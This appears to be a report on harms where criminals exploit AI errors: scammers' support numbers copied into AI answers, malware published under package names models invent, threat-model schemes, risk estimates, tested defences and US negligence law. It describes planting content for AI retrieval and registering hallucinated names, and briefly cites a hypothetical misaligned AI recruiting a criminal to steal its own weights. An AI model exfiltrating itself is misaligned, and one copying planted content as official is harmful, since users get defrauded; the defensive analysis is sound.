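Aurascape's lead researcher, Qi Deng, said that the model was not "hallucinating a random phone number" and that the assistant "does exactly what it was designed to do". On this view, the model accurately reports what it finds on the web, and whoever planted the false information is responsible for it. Seer's 93% fits this account, since the products rarely gave a number that their source did not contain. The OECD monitor entry *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) similarly describes the systems' outputs as "maliciously manipulated".

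But Perplexity erred by presenting the number as official without checking it. A page by an unknown writer on someone else's website is not enough evidence for that claim. If Perplexity had described the number as one listed for Emirates in an unidentified document on a university site, the answer would have been accurate, and few people would have called.

If a company publishes its support number, a careful person would give the company's own website more weight than any number of strangers. That limits the defense that a careful person might also be fooled if dozens of apparently separate pages agreed. Blumenthal and Lily Ray, who works on search at the marketing firm Amsive, told the Post that Google has databases of vetted business information and should take support numbers only from them. Perplexity's reply to Gizmodo shows that an AI product can detect conflicting numbers and avoid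 choosing one, but one reporter's test can't establish how reliably it does so.

Google's response to one case also suggests that the scammer is not the only source of the error. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an AI Overview that presented a fraudulent email as legitimate. Google acknowledged in its reply that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The fault may also lie partly in the search system that selects pages for the model. A model that receives only planted pages cannot quote the right number, though it could still avoid calling the wrong one official.

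AI systems also misdirect customers when no scammer is involved. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the two chatbots gave a Spanish engineer's private number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses, and he received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. Android Authority mentions an AI Overview that sent one company's customers to an unrelated firm. These answers are clearly errors. When an answer gives a scammer's number instead, the only difference is who picks up the phone, because the answer still falsely states that the number belongs to the company.

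Swiggy Instamart is a harder case for any AI product because it has no phone line, so every number listed for it online is false and comparing pages can't reveal a correct one. The correct answer is that there is no number to call. In Seer's test, the products did sometimes reply that a company offered no phone support.

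## Where threat models place these harms and how the risk can be estimated

Planning also depends on whether a fake support number is treated as the model's error or only as the scammer's attack. Safety and security teams work from threat models, which describe who might cause harm and how. If a threat model has one category for honest mistakes and another for attacks, each team may assume that the other is responsible for a harm involving both. Two examples can test how well the main schemes handle such a harm. In one, a programmer installs a malicious package whose name a model invented. In the other, a traveller calls a fake airline number that a model copied from a scammer's page.

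### Schemes that sort by intent

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly out of malice, and accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. The invented package is an accident, since nobody meant the model to make up a name. It is misuse only in a weak sense, because the opportunist may have questioned a model to find the name, but the harmful answer went to someone else. The fake number fits neither category well, because the scammer may never have used an AI product and the model may have summarised its sources much as its developers intended.

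Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly criticize this division for drawing attention to the last step before the harm, when the causal chain is often much longer. A company that sees the package case as an accident will try to make its model more accurate, while one that sees it as misuse will look for the criminal. Either could overlook the registry that let a stranger take the name, or the installer that ran the stranger's code without a warning.

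They therefore add a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. No single case of an invented package meets this test, because a correct answer, an unclaimed name or a cautious programmer would have prevented it. The overall pattern comes much closer, because another opportunist can register the next name for free after the police arrest one, and other companies' models will still invent some of the same names after one provider corrects its model.

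Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a technical failure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. But engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that sudden stops would make the car look bad. A company might likewise let its coding assistant skip web searches to make it faster or cheaper, though nobody has published evidence that this explains the skipped searches in the agent experiments.

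Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into four categories. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system's outputs directly cause harm without the system knowing they would. Structural risks arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

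Both examples are closest to the mistakes category but don't quite fit its definition. An invented package name doesn't cause harm directly, because an outsider must first publish malware under it. Shah and colleagues also treat mistakes as having no adversary, and recommend standard safety engineering for them, such as testing. Testing is less reassuring when someone is searching for the remaining errors. Their misuse category does include an adversary, but it is the user, who is the victim in both examples.

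Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and don't cover everything. For mixed cases, they suggest combining the defences for each category, and leave defences designed for particular mixtures to future work. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. The scheme therefore allows for a mistake and a hostile outsider in the same case, but a team has to notice the combination itself.

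The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many earlier frameworks, has a similar difficulty. It classifies the cause of each risk by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. In both examples, an AI system makes an unintentional error after deployment and a human then intentionally exploits it. An entry with only one answer per question has to omit one of these causes or use the category "other", so two linked entries would describe the harm better.

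### Whether frontier safety frameworks cover the outsider

Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out when a powerful model needs extra protection. Google DeepMind uses its framework to put the misuse part of its strategy into practice. According to Shah and colleagues, the company works out how a bad actor could cause severe harm with a model, then tests whether the model has the necessary capabilities. If it does, the company adds protections, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and guarding its weights against theft.

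These protections would do little about an invented package. Both the opportunist looking for the name and the programmer who later receives it can ask ordinary programming questions, which give no grounds for a refusal or a monitoring alert. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure harmful skills, so they don't cover the errors this attack depends on. With a fake support number, the scammer may never use the model, so restricting access to it would make no difference.

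The omission is partly deliberate. Shah and colleagues limit their approach to harm serious enough to significantly affect humanity, and exclude mistakes and structural risks from the paper. They expect mistakes to cause such harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. A company could reasonably leave scams to its product security and anti-fraud teams, and Google did send the report on agents that invent repository addresses to a product team. But a company can follow its frontier framework fully and still have no one responsible for handling cases where outsiders exploit its model's ordinary errors.

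Shah and colleagues briefly list four defences against mistakes: making models more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, releasing them in stages, and using "shields" that check whether an AI system's action is safe. Shields fit these harms most closely because they could stop an installation whether or not an attacker was exploiting the wrong package name.

### Security catalogues

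Software security schemes handle the combination better. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, included misinformation in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, gives two scenarios. In one, attackers find package names that coding assistants often invent and publish malware under them. In the other, a company's inaccurate medical chatbot harms patients without any attacker. The entry also discusses overreliance, where users trust an answer without checking it, so it covers the model, the outsider and the user.

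OWASP's list has a separate supply-chain category, where readers might expect to find package attacks, but it covers the integrity of the training data, models and deployment platforms behind an AI product. In slopsquatting, the product can be intact while its answer brings malware into the user's software. A team that checked only the supply-chain category could therefore miss this risk.

The fake support number also counts as misinformation, but the 2025 entry describes misinformation mainly as invention, bias or missing information, not as copying from a scammer. Its first recommended defence is to have the model retrieve verified information from trusted databases. That would help if the database held each company's real number, but not if the model searched the open web.

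OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and its definition now includes false information that influences an automated workflow or an agent's action, as well as a person's decision. The definition can therefore cover agents that install packages themselves. Excessive agency (giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth to third. SC Media reports that supply-chain risks are in fourth place.

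The ranks reflect practitioners' judgement as well as recorded incidents. OWASP notes that if only incidents counted, prompt injection, which is still first, would not make the top ten, while misinformation would be one of the leading threats. It says security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Neither the rank nor the incident count estimates how much money people lose.

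The most specific entries are in ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems kept by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. The July 2026 version of MITRE ATLAS (2026) divides the exploitation of invented names into two techniques. "Discover LLM Hallucinations" is finding the names, and "Publish Hallucinated Entities" is creating something under them. The entries mention packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names and email addresses. According to the entries, an error found in one model may also harm users of another. They do not mention phone numbers, and a planted number would not belong there anyway, because the model copies it from a page rather than inventing it.

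Planted support numbers fit two other ATLAS entries. One covers writing content for an AI system to retrieve in order to influence its users, and the other covers placing false content in the material the system searches. Both can apply to false information that contains no hidden instructions. ATLAS can therefore describe both examples, but only from the attacker's side. It offers little help in deciding whether the provider should have caught the error.

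ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. In MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the lowest rating, Feasible, means a technique has worked in research, and the highest, Realized, means attackers have used it in a real incident. All four techniques have the middle rating, Demonstrated. This seems right for invented names, because Unit 42 reported criminals using domains that models also invent but did not show that the criminals got the names from a model. The rating looks low for planted content, since scammers' numbers have appeared in real AI answers and reached at least one well-documented victim. One possible defence is that some of those scammers were writing for ordinary search engines. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so the ratings could soon change.

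D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to defences through the artifacts both involve, such as files and network traffic. Its entry for *Publish Hallucinated Entities* repeats the ATLAS definition but lists no artifacts yet.

A wrong category can lead an investigator to look for the wrong cause. The machine-written OECD incident entry on fake support numbers lists the cause as "prompt injection attacks". In the documented cases, however, the scammers' pages gave a false number that would also have misled a human reader. An engineer who took the label literally would search those pages for hidden instructions to the model and might find nothing wrong.

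### The risk as a product

A classification doesn't show how large the risk is. A simple estimate multiplies the links of the chain:

Expected loss = requests × chance of error × chance the wrong thing is in hostile hands × chance the user acts × average loss

Each chance should be estimated only from cases where the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that the user acts, for example, should be based on people who received a hostile name, not on everyone who uses the product. If any term is zero, the loss is zero, so a high error rate alone doesn't establish a high risk.

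Published figures allow a rough estimate of the risk from invented packages. At the 2.75% rate Churilov measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a million code requests would produce 27,500 answers containing an invented name. Of the 2,282 names invented by the five models he tested, one is known to have later carried malware. If all the names were equally common, about 12 of the 27,500 answers would include that one. If it were ten times as common as the average, about 120 would.

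| Assumption | Answers pointing to malware, per million requests |
|---|---|
| One hostile name of average frequency, lowest error rate of the five models (2.15%) | 9 |
| The same, at 2.75% | 12 |
| The same, at the highest rate (3.39%) | 15 |
| One hostile name, ten times the average frequency, at 2.75% | 120 |
| 23 hostile names of average frequency, at 2.75% | 277 |

The last row adds the 22 registered packages that Churilov did not inspect and counts them all as malicious. It is very unlikely that they all are, but this gives an upper limit for the known registrations.

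Several of these assumptions make 12 too high or too low. The calculation applies one model's error rate to names pooled from five models. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 never invents the malicious name, its users' risk from that name is zero. The calculation also assumes that the malware stays available the whole time. If the registry removed it after three days and the requests were spread evenly over 30 days, the estimate would fall from 12 to about one. The figure of a million requests is also arbitrary, and at a billion the same calculation gives about 12,000 answers.

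Nobody has published a usable figure for the next term, the chance that the user acts. If one programmer in ten installed the package, 12 answers would lead to about one installation and 120 to about 12. An agent that installs packages without asking could install it after nearly every answer. The average loss is just as uncertain, since an installation on an empty test machine may cause no loss and one on a computer with access to a cryptocurrency wallet may cause a large one.

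The calculation is more useful for comparing the terms. The five models' error rates differ by a factor of about 1.6, so choosing the best of them changes the result only modestly. The share of names registered by opportunists could change it far more. If they registered 100 of the 2,282 names instead of one, the risk would rise a hundredfold even if the models stayed the same. The estimate is low now because few hostile registrations are known, and that number depends on what opportunists choose to do.

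### Why averages mislead

Multiplying averages is reliable only if the terms are unrelated. If a model invents 100 names, one of which accounts for 40% of its invented answers, an opportunist who registers that name controls only 1% of the names but would receive 40% of the affected users. A better estimate would calculate the risk for each name separately, using that name's own frequency and chance of being hostile, and then add the results.

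Churilov's data suggest how large the difference could be. The names that all five models invented appeared about 26 times each, compared with 2.8 times for the average invented name. That is about nine times as often, so the tenfold assumption in the table is realistic. If opportunists controlled all 104 shared names, an estimate based on the number of names would be about 1,250 dangerous answers per million requests, while one weighted by frequency would be about 11,700. Opportunists could not take all 104, because the registries block some of them.

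So far, people have registered the shared names no more often than the others, so the simple average may describe the current risk reasonably well. But it may greatly understate what someone could achieve by deliberately exploiting the shared names.

The chance that the user acts may also depend on the name. Names only one character away from a registered package account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions of shared names. A programmer would probably question such a name less often than an unfamiliar one, so some of the most common invented names may also be among the most convincing.

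#### Correlated errors

Even a correct average does not show how losses are distributed. If a million people each have an independent one-in-100,000 chance of installing malware, about ten of them will install it, and the number will rarely be much above 15. If instead 1% of them install a package under the same invented name, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an opportunist controls that name, the average is still ten victims, but usually there are none, and one time in a thousand there are 10,000.

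The second situation is closer to slopsquatting. The opportunist publishes one package, and everyone who receives that name and installs it gets the same malware. Each further victim requires almost nothing more from the opportunist. Because different companies' models make some of the same errors, having many providers spreads the risk less than one might expect. Churilov recommends that researchers routinely report which invented names several models share, since testing one model can't reveal this.

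Shared errors also make asking a second model a weaker precaution. If the second model gives the same package name, the user may take that as confirmation, though both models may have learned the mistake from similar text. Churilov's test doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, because his models were answering programming questions. A model asked directly whether a package exists might do better, particularly if it looked the name up.

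### Planted content

A scammer controls a fake support number from the start, so researchers can't separate the chance of error from the chance of hostile control in the same way. They should instead measure the share of answers that contain a scammer's number. The estimated loss is then requests × share of answers with a scammer's number × chance the user calls × average loss.

Netcraft's 2026 test supplies such a figure for malicious web links, about 1.7% of answers to login questions. A million similar questions would produce about 17,000 such answers. This figure already includes hostile control, so multiplying by a separate chance of it would count it twice. The 17,000 can't be compared directly with the 12 for packages, because the malicious link could be any of about seven in an answer, whereas an invented package often appears in code that the user means to run. Still, the gap suggests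 that a low rate of wrong answers can be more dangerous than a higher one if criminals already control what the wrong answers point to.

For phone numbers, even the combined figure is missing. Seer Interactive's 36% can't be used because it includes genuine numbers for other departments. Any measured rate would also change over time. Scammers can publish more pages about the brands and questions where such pages work, so the chance of a hostile answer depends on their effort as well as on the model.

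### Whether small losses could become large

Most known losses are those of ordinary fraud, such as card charges of hundreds or thousands of dollars. Agents are a reason for greater concern because many copies can act on a wrong name at once, before a person sees it. An agent may also have access to passwords, private files and other company systems, so losses could be largest when nobody checks.

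Shared dependencies could multiply the damage. Li and Gao mention ua-parser-js, an npm package with seven million weekly downloads, which attackers hijacked in 2021 to deliver malware. If the maintainer of such a package, or the maintainer's agent, installed a malicious package registered under an invented name, the malware could steal the credentials for publishing updates. The opportunist could then send malicious code to people who had never used an AI model. Nobody has documented a case that followed this path from an invented name, though each step is familiar from other attacks.

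Critical systems are also a concern. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. An outsider who controlled what such an agent installed could choose what damage to cause and when. The llms.txt decoys did reach a Fortune 500 company's network, but that is much less than controlling a power grid, and the mistakes involved were in companies' documentation.

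There is a good case that these chains will remain ordinary crime. An opportunist who registers an invented name can't choose who installs it, so the method is poorly suited to attacking a particular hospital or power company. Serious attackers also have better methods. The attackers who hijacked ua-parser-js reached a huge audience without any AI error, and the North Korean group that Amazon described got into most of its packages by deceiving maintainers. By comparison, the invented name react-codeshift drew only a few downloads a day. Nearly all the known routes to a large software attack would still exist if models stopped inventing names.

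Fake support numbers seem especially unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe. Scammers have to talk each caller into paying, so the number of calls they can handle limits the number of victims. Automated voices could raise that limit, and the total loss could become large, but it would still come from many separate thefts, which would give banks and phone companies time to notice.

The case for packages is less settled, because a very rare loss can matter as much as all the common ones. If 12 installations each cost $1,000, the total loss would be $12,000. If each also carried a one-in-a-million chance of starting a billion-dollar attack, the expected loss would rise by another $12,000. These numbers are made up, and no available data could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. A few dozen known cases without a disaster are therefore weak evidence about how likely one is.

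The disagreement is largely about whether invented names would give attackers access they could not easily get another way. They probably would not when the targets are human programmers, who are already exposed to phishing, misspelled packages and hijacked accounts. Agents could change this, because a company may train its staff to distrust strangers' links and still run an agent that installs any package it names, on a machine that holds the credentials for publishing the company's software. Researchers could estimate that danger by measuring how often agents with such credentials install packages without a check, but no published study has done so.

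## Which defences have been tested, and who could apply them

Checking a package before installing it is one way to stop the attack, but other parties can act earlier. A provider can prevent its model from giving an invented name, and a host can prevent an opportunist from registering it. Most of the published tests concern invented packages.

### Keeping invented names out of the answer

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes invented package names impossible by changing the probabilities a model gives to each possible next fragment of text. The program intervenes only once the model starts a "pip install" command. It then rules out every fragment that can't lead to one of the 706,618 names on PyPI's list. If the list contained only "redis" and "requests", a model that had written "re" could continue only towards one of those names, and couldn't stop before completing it.

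Liu and colleagues tried this on five small open models. Invented names had made up 3.3 to 8.4% of the packages the models recommended, and the program reduced this to zero for all five. Answers took 7 to 28% longer, an increase of 0.06 to 0.58 seconds.

The zero follows from the design, since any name on the list counts as valid. A model blocked from writing an invented name has to write a real one instead, and the researchers didn't measure how often that was the package the user needed. The models' scores on a standard coding test stayed the same, but that test asks for short functions, so the program probably intervened rarely. The program covers only install commands in chat answers, and doesn't yet cover agents at work or the files in which projects list their packages. It needs access to the model's internal probabilities, so only the provider, or someone running an open model, can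 apply it.

Providers can instead retrain the model, but this can make it worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on examples without invented packages. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of invented names fell from 16.1% to 2.7% in the first model and from 26.3% to 10.3% in the second. But the share of coding problems they solved also fell, from 72.6% to 45.7% in the first and from 18.3% to 4.3% in the second.

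Unlearning is meant to be more selective. The method in *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) uses varied prompts to provoke invented package names and checks each name against a saved copy of PyPI's list. It then trains the model to avoid the invented names while preserving its other behaviour. The trained model needs no lookup when it answers, but the provider has to repeat the process for every new model.

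Other defences leave the model unchanged and alter the prompt or the way the model chooses its words. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven of them on eight small open models and four programming languages. Retrieval, which looks up relevant packages in the registry and adds them to the prompt, worked best on average, reducing the share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. But for JavaScript it increased the share in seven of the eight models, and by an average of 12.7 percentage points across all eight, perhaps because the index of npm packages was poor. Having the model review its own answer and having it always choose the most probable next fragment of text each reduced the overall share to 25.6%.

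None of the seven defences was reliable when the prompt told the model to install a fake package. Without a defence, 47% to 93% of the packages the models then named were invented, depending on the model and language. Retrieval reduced the share to 11% for one model in Python, but for Ruby no defence got any model below 55%. A user could easily write such a prompt in good faith after copying a wrong name from a tutorial or another chatbot.

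Agents can look up package names themselves. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security firm Trend Micro, Park found that coding agents invented roughly half as many packages as plain models. Some of that drop would probably have occurred anyway, because Park tested the agents only on the ten tasks where the plain models had done worst. Cursor did best when it had live search tools, but it still sometimes mistook a JavaScript package's name for a Python one.

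A product update can greatly reduce wrong addresses for one wording of a request but not for another. Spira and colleagues compared two versions of Cursor CLI with the same model and project. The older version gave a wrong address in 65 to 75% of runs. The newer version searched first in 95% of runs with one wording and was wrong in about 6%, but with another wording it searched in only 10% and was wrong in 90%. The researchers suggest building the search into the tool that fetches files, so that it happens however the request is worded, but they haven't tested this.

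### Why a registered name passes the check

Defences that rely on the registry become weaker once an opportunist publishes a package under an invented name. The registry then correctly lists the package, but the listing doesn't show whether it is the one the user needs. Park warns that a PyPI lookup can therefore give a false sense of security.

About six months after Churilov's survey, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names. An existence check at that point would have caught the other 2,257, or 99%, but missed all 25, including the one known to have carried malware. A provider could therefore almost eliminate invented names, as researchers usually count them, without preventing any of the loss.

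A copy of PyPI's package list from January would exclude a name that an attacker registered in March, but it would also exclude every legitimate package published since January. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the list regularly, which would let in both the attacker's package and the legitimate ones. A provider could compromise by admitting new names only after they have some record of legitimate use.

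Existence checks are still useful. They stop harmless errors from spreading into documentation, where an attacker might later find them, and they alert the user to a wrong name while it is still unregistered.

### Checks before installation

To catch names that are already registered, a tool has to examine the package as well as check the list. Raj and Sahu's detector checks whether a package exists on PyPI, then scores it on ten features of its name and public record. If the detector flags a package, the model tries again, and if the second attempt is also flagged, a larger model takes over. Of 300 prompts, 186 produced code with no flagged package on the first attempt. The retry succeeded for 28 more and the larger model for another 14, bringing the total to 228, or 76%. For the other 72, the user would get a warning.

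Raj and Sahu call the 228 results hallucination-free because their own detector flagged nothing in them, so a malicious package with a convincing record would count as clean. Half of the detector's 179 flags were for names already on PyPI, which an existence check would have let through. The researchers didn't check whether those packages were malicious, and several have the import names of well-known projects, so the figure doesn't show that half of the flagged names were malicious.

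A simple rule using two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, worked as well as the trained classifier. Both features are weak evidence that a package is legitimate, because new legitimate packages can look suspicious for months and a careful attacker might fill in a better record. The biggest gains came from fixing more basic errors, such as an early version mistaking ordinary English words for packages. These fixes helped reduce the share of prompts on which the first model gave up from 79% to about 30%.

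Hillah and colleagues give each package a probability instead of a verdict. Their check of package records added ten flags across 1,734 programs, all for two recently registered packages with no named author. Neither is known to be malicious. The tool rated each at about 30%, based on the researchers' judgement rather than past cases. An employer could have someone review such packages instead of blocking them automatically.

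People are likely to switch off a check that raises too many false alarms. The name and source checks in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) flagged five of the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages, each because its name was one character away from another package's. That is a low rate, but popular packages are the easiest to recognise as safe, so obscure ones would probably set off more alarms. The paper also reports that the same model caught an attack in one agent product and missed it in another. It therefore recommends fixed rules that run before every installation, as well as better training.

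An employer has several such rules to choose from:

- **Approval.** A person confirms each new package. This helps if the screen shows the package's age and publisher, but much less if it shows only a plausible name.
- **Allow-lists.** Staff and agents can install only packages the company has reviewed. This stops a malicious package even if it is on the registry, unless a reviewer lets it through. It costs reviewers' time and makes programmers wait.
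- **Delays.** The installer refuses anything published in, say, the past two weeks. This gives scanners time to find malware, but an opportunist can wait too. Some malware is also hard to spot in advance, such as the PhantomRaven packages, which fetched their harmful code only during installation.
- **Isolation.** The agent works in a sealed environment with limited network access, as Park recommends. This limits the damage, but the intruder can still take whatever the agent can reach. NanoClaw's developers made both points when they replied to Spira and colleagues.

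### What registries and registrars can do

A registry can block everyone from registering a name, whichever model invented it. PyPI already blocks many names, including 68 of the 109 PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list.

npm leaves harmless placeholders in place of removed malware. These protect anyone who installs the package later, but they also make the name pass an existence check. A registry can avoid this problem by blocking the name without publishing anything under it, so that the installation fails and the user learns that the name was wrong.

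Defensive registration also uses harmless packages, as Eriksen did with react-codeshift. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms register likely mistakes themselves and redirect visitors to the real project. This could work well for a repository with one obvious original, but would work less well for react-codeshift, which looks like a blend of two tools.

Reserving only the names that all five models invented would cover a large share of the mentions. But it would miss more than 2,000 rarer names, and new models may invent others. Reserving all the invented names would also take sensible names away from honest programmers, who may have registered most of the 25.

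Spira and colleagues also propose that platforms such as GitHub stop different accounts from using the same project name. That would block many of the wrong addresses in their tests, but it would also disrupt a lot of ordinary work, because programmers routinely copy a project to their own account under its original name to work on it.

Defensive registration costs more for domains because the owner has to pay every year. Unit 42 found about 87,630 dead addresses for 913 brands whose main domain nobody had registered. Even if every address had a different domain, each brand would have to register an average of about 96, which would cost $960 a year assuming $10 per domain. A large bank could easily afford this, but a phisher could still use any name the bank missed.

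Brands can instead watch for new domain registrations and ask the registrar or hosting company to act when a fake site appears. In the postal marketplace case, Unit 42's models had produced the domain before anyone registered it, so a warning was possible in principle. But a registrar can't tell from the name alone what the buyer intends, and a complaint after the site opens may come too late to protect the first visitors.

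### Confirming a phone number

An AI product could show only support numbers that appear on the company's own website, and otherwise give the customer a link to the company's contact page. As a rough estimate from Seer Interactive's test, this rule would have withheld 36% of the numbers the products gave, including some genuine ones, if the test's overall figure is right.

The rule works only if the product can identify the company's real website. If it mistakes a cloned site for the real one, the fake number on the clone will pass the check. A maintained list of official domains would reduce this risk for large brands, but small businesses may have no website to check. Google has said it is working on rarer queries, where such a list would probably have the most gaps.

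Phone carriers could also disconnect scammers' numbers. The fake airline support pages that Woodard found all listed the same number, so disconnecting it would have made every page useless. The scammer could get another number, but would then have to plant it again. The carrier would need good evidence first, because a false report could cut off a real business.

### The disclosure dilemma

A host can't block a name it doesn't know about, so somebody has to send it a list, and an opportunist could use the same list to choose names to register. Even if the list is kept private, a determined opportunist could run a survey like Churilov's. But a public list would spare others that work and show them which names several models share. Churilov's accidental publication produced no detectable rise in registrations, though his test could have missed a substantial one.

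Private disclosure is fairly practical for invented package names because most programmers use a few registries. Many companies sell domains, so a full list of invented web addresses would have to go to far more people. A researcher could instead send each brand only the addresses that imitate it.

It can also be hard to find someone to act on a report. When Spira and colleagues reported their findings to Anthropic's and xAI's reward programmes, each referred them to another address. xAI's safety team sent a general reply, and Anthropic's second address had not answered by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

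A researcher could also publish the list as hashes, which are scrambled versions of the names. A registry could then check each new upload against the list, but nobody could read the names directly from it. Opportunists could still test their own guesses against the hashes to learn which names models invent.

Fake support numbers don't create the same dilemma, because the scammer already controls the number. Reporting it quickly to carriers, banks and AI companies gives the scammer nothing new.

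### Who can prevent each chain most cheaply

The best-placed party depends on the type of chain and on whether an opportunist has already taken the name.

| Chain | Cheapest measure | Who can take it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package, name still free | Check the registry before answering | Provider | Somebody registers the name later |
| Invented package, malware published | Remove it and block the name | Registry | Nobody has noticed the malware |
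| Agent fetches the wrong project | Search before every download | Agent's developer | The search finds a similar project |
| Invented domain | Give the address from a list of official sites | Provider | The brand is not on the list |
| Planted support number | Show only numbers from the company's own site | Provider | The product mistakes a fake site for the real one |

The main argument for having the provider run checks is scale. The program that Liu and colleagues built added about a quarter of a second per answer on average, or about 70 hours of waiting over a million answers. If a million users each spent 30 seconds looking up a package instead, they would need more than 8,000 hours. The provider also decides whether its product presents a phone number as official. The argument for relying on the provider is weaker once someone has registered a malicious package, because the registry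 has better information about it. And nobody can apply a check centrally to an open model that people run on their own computers.

Registries can protect users of every model, including open ones. They hold the uploaded files, know when each account was created and can remove a package for everyone. But they can't see models' answers, and strict rules would burden many honest publishers. GitHub's reply that people should be able to use available names is reasonable for a single registration, but less so for a name researchers have already reported.

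Individual users are usually the least able to catch these mistakes. They see one answer, often have little to compare it with, and may have asked because they didn't know the correct name. Employers can do much more. For example, a company that lets an agent install software on a machine holding its publishing credentials can restrict those credentials or require an allow-list. The company is also the only party that knows what the agent can reach, so its case for acting is strongest where a mistake would do the most damage.

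Companies whose customers search for help can also prevent some of the harm cheaply by publishing their domains and phone numbers on a page that is easy to find. A company with no phone line can say so there, which gives AI products a correct answer to repeat.

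## How United States law treats a provider when a criminal exploits its error

The company that could prevent a harm most cheaply doesn't always have to pay for it. In the United States, a victim would probably sue the provider for negligence, which is mainly state law developed by judges case by case. The victim must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused the loss. The provider can then raise defences, some of them under federal law.

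Nobody appears to have sued an AI company over a scam phone number in an answer, and the published accounts of invented packages don't mention a lawsuit either. Predictions of how a court would rule therefore rest on older cases. This section applies those cases to the programmer who installs an invented package and the traveller who calls a fake airline number, the same two examples used to test the threat models.

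### A crime between the error and the loss

Courts start from two principles that conflict in these cases. Everyone must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risks, but private persons have no general duty to protect others from crime. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text, includes a case in which a sexual assault victim sued a landlord and the court had to reconcile the two principles. An AI provider would rely on the second principle. The programmer would rely on the first, because the instruction to install the package came from the provider's own product, which goes beyond failing to stop a criminal.

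Even a careless provider may escape liability if the crime counts as an intervening act, meaning a later act by someone else that cuts off the earlier party's liability. The usual starting point is the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of American case law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 448 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime normally cuts off the liability of someone who only created the opportunity for it, unless they realised, or should have realised, that somebody might take the opportunity.

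The American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449 Tortious or Criminal Acts* goes further. Its heading describes crimes "the Probability of Which Makes Actor's Conduct Negligent", and such a crime doesn't cut off the negligent person's liability. For example, a guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked is careless because of the risk of burglary, so a burglary doesn't excuse the guard.

The classic test case involves a car owner who leaves the keys in the ignition. A thief takes the car, drives badly and injures someone, who then sues the owner. Michigan's highest court allowed such a claim in *Davis v. Thornton* (1970). But according to *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009), states that bar these claims outright outnumber those that allow them by about two to one, and many others require an unusually high and obvious risk of theft.

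The Restatement (Third) is more favourable to victims. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows someone else's wrongdoing. Section 34 limits the careless party's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line, where an enraged train driver deliberately runs it down. The carmaker isn't liable, just as it wouldn't be if a sinkhole had swallowed the car, because neither event is the kind of risk that makes a stalling car dangerous.

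Malware published under an invented package name is much less like the sinkhole. If nobody registers the name, the error only wastes a few minutes, so the main reason for a provider to take care is that somebody might register it. The same is true of an unverified support number, since the worst likely outcome is that a scammer answers. Under the Restatement's approach, the crime would therefore be a weak defence in both examples.

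### Enabling torts

The law professor Robert Rabin named this kind of liability in a 1999 essay, "Enabling Torts". As Goldberg and Zipursky describe the idea, carelessly enabling someone else's wrong is ordinary negligence and needs no special rules. One of Rabin's main examples was *Vince v. Wilson* (1989), in which a great-aunt paid for her grandnephew's car, knowing that he had no licence and abused drugs or alcohol. Vermont's highest court let his injured passenger sue both her and the car dealer. *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* describes courts as increasingly willing to hold people liable for crimes they enabled.

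Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement (Third) adopted this idea without enough support in the cases. Most courts don't hold a seller liable for selling a car to a bad driver, and they have refused to hold banks liable for financing such a sale. A federal judge had let shooting victims sue gun makers for careless marketing, but New York's highest court rejected that reading of its law in 2001. An Indiana court dismissed a claim that a phone company should have foreseen that its phones would distract drivers, because driving carefully is the driver's responsibility.

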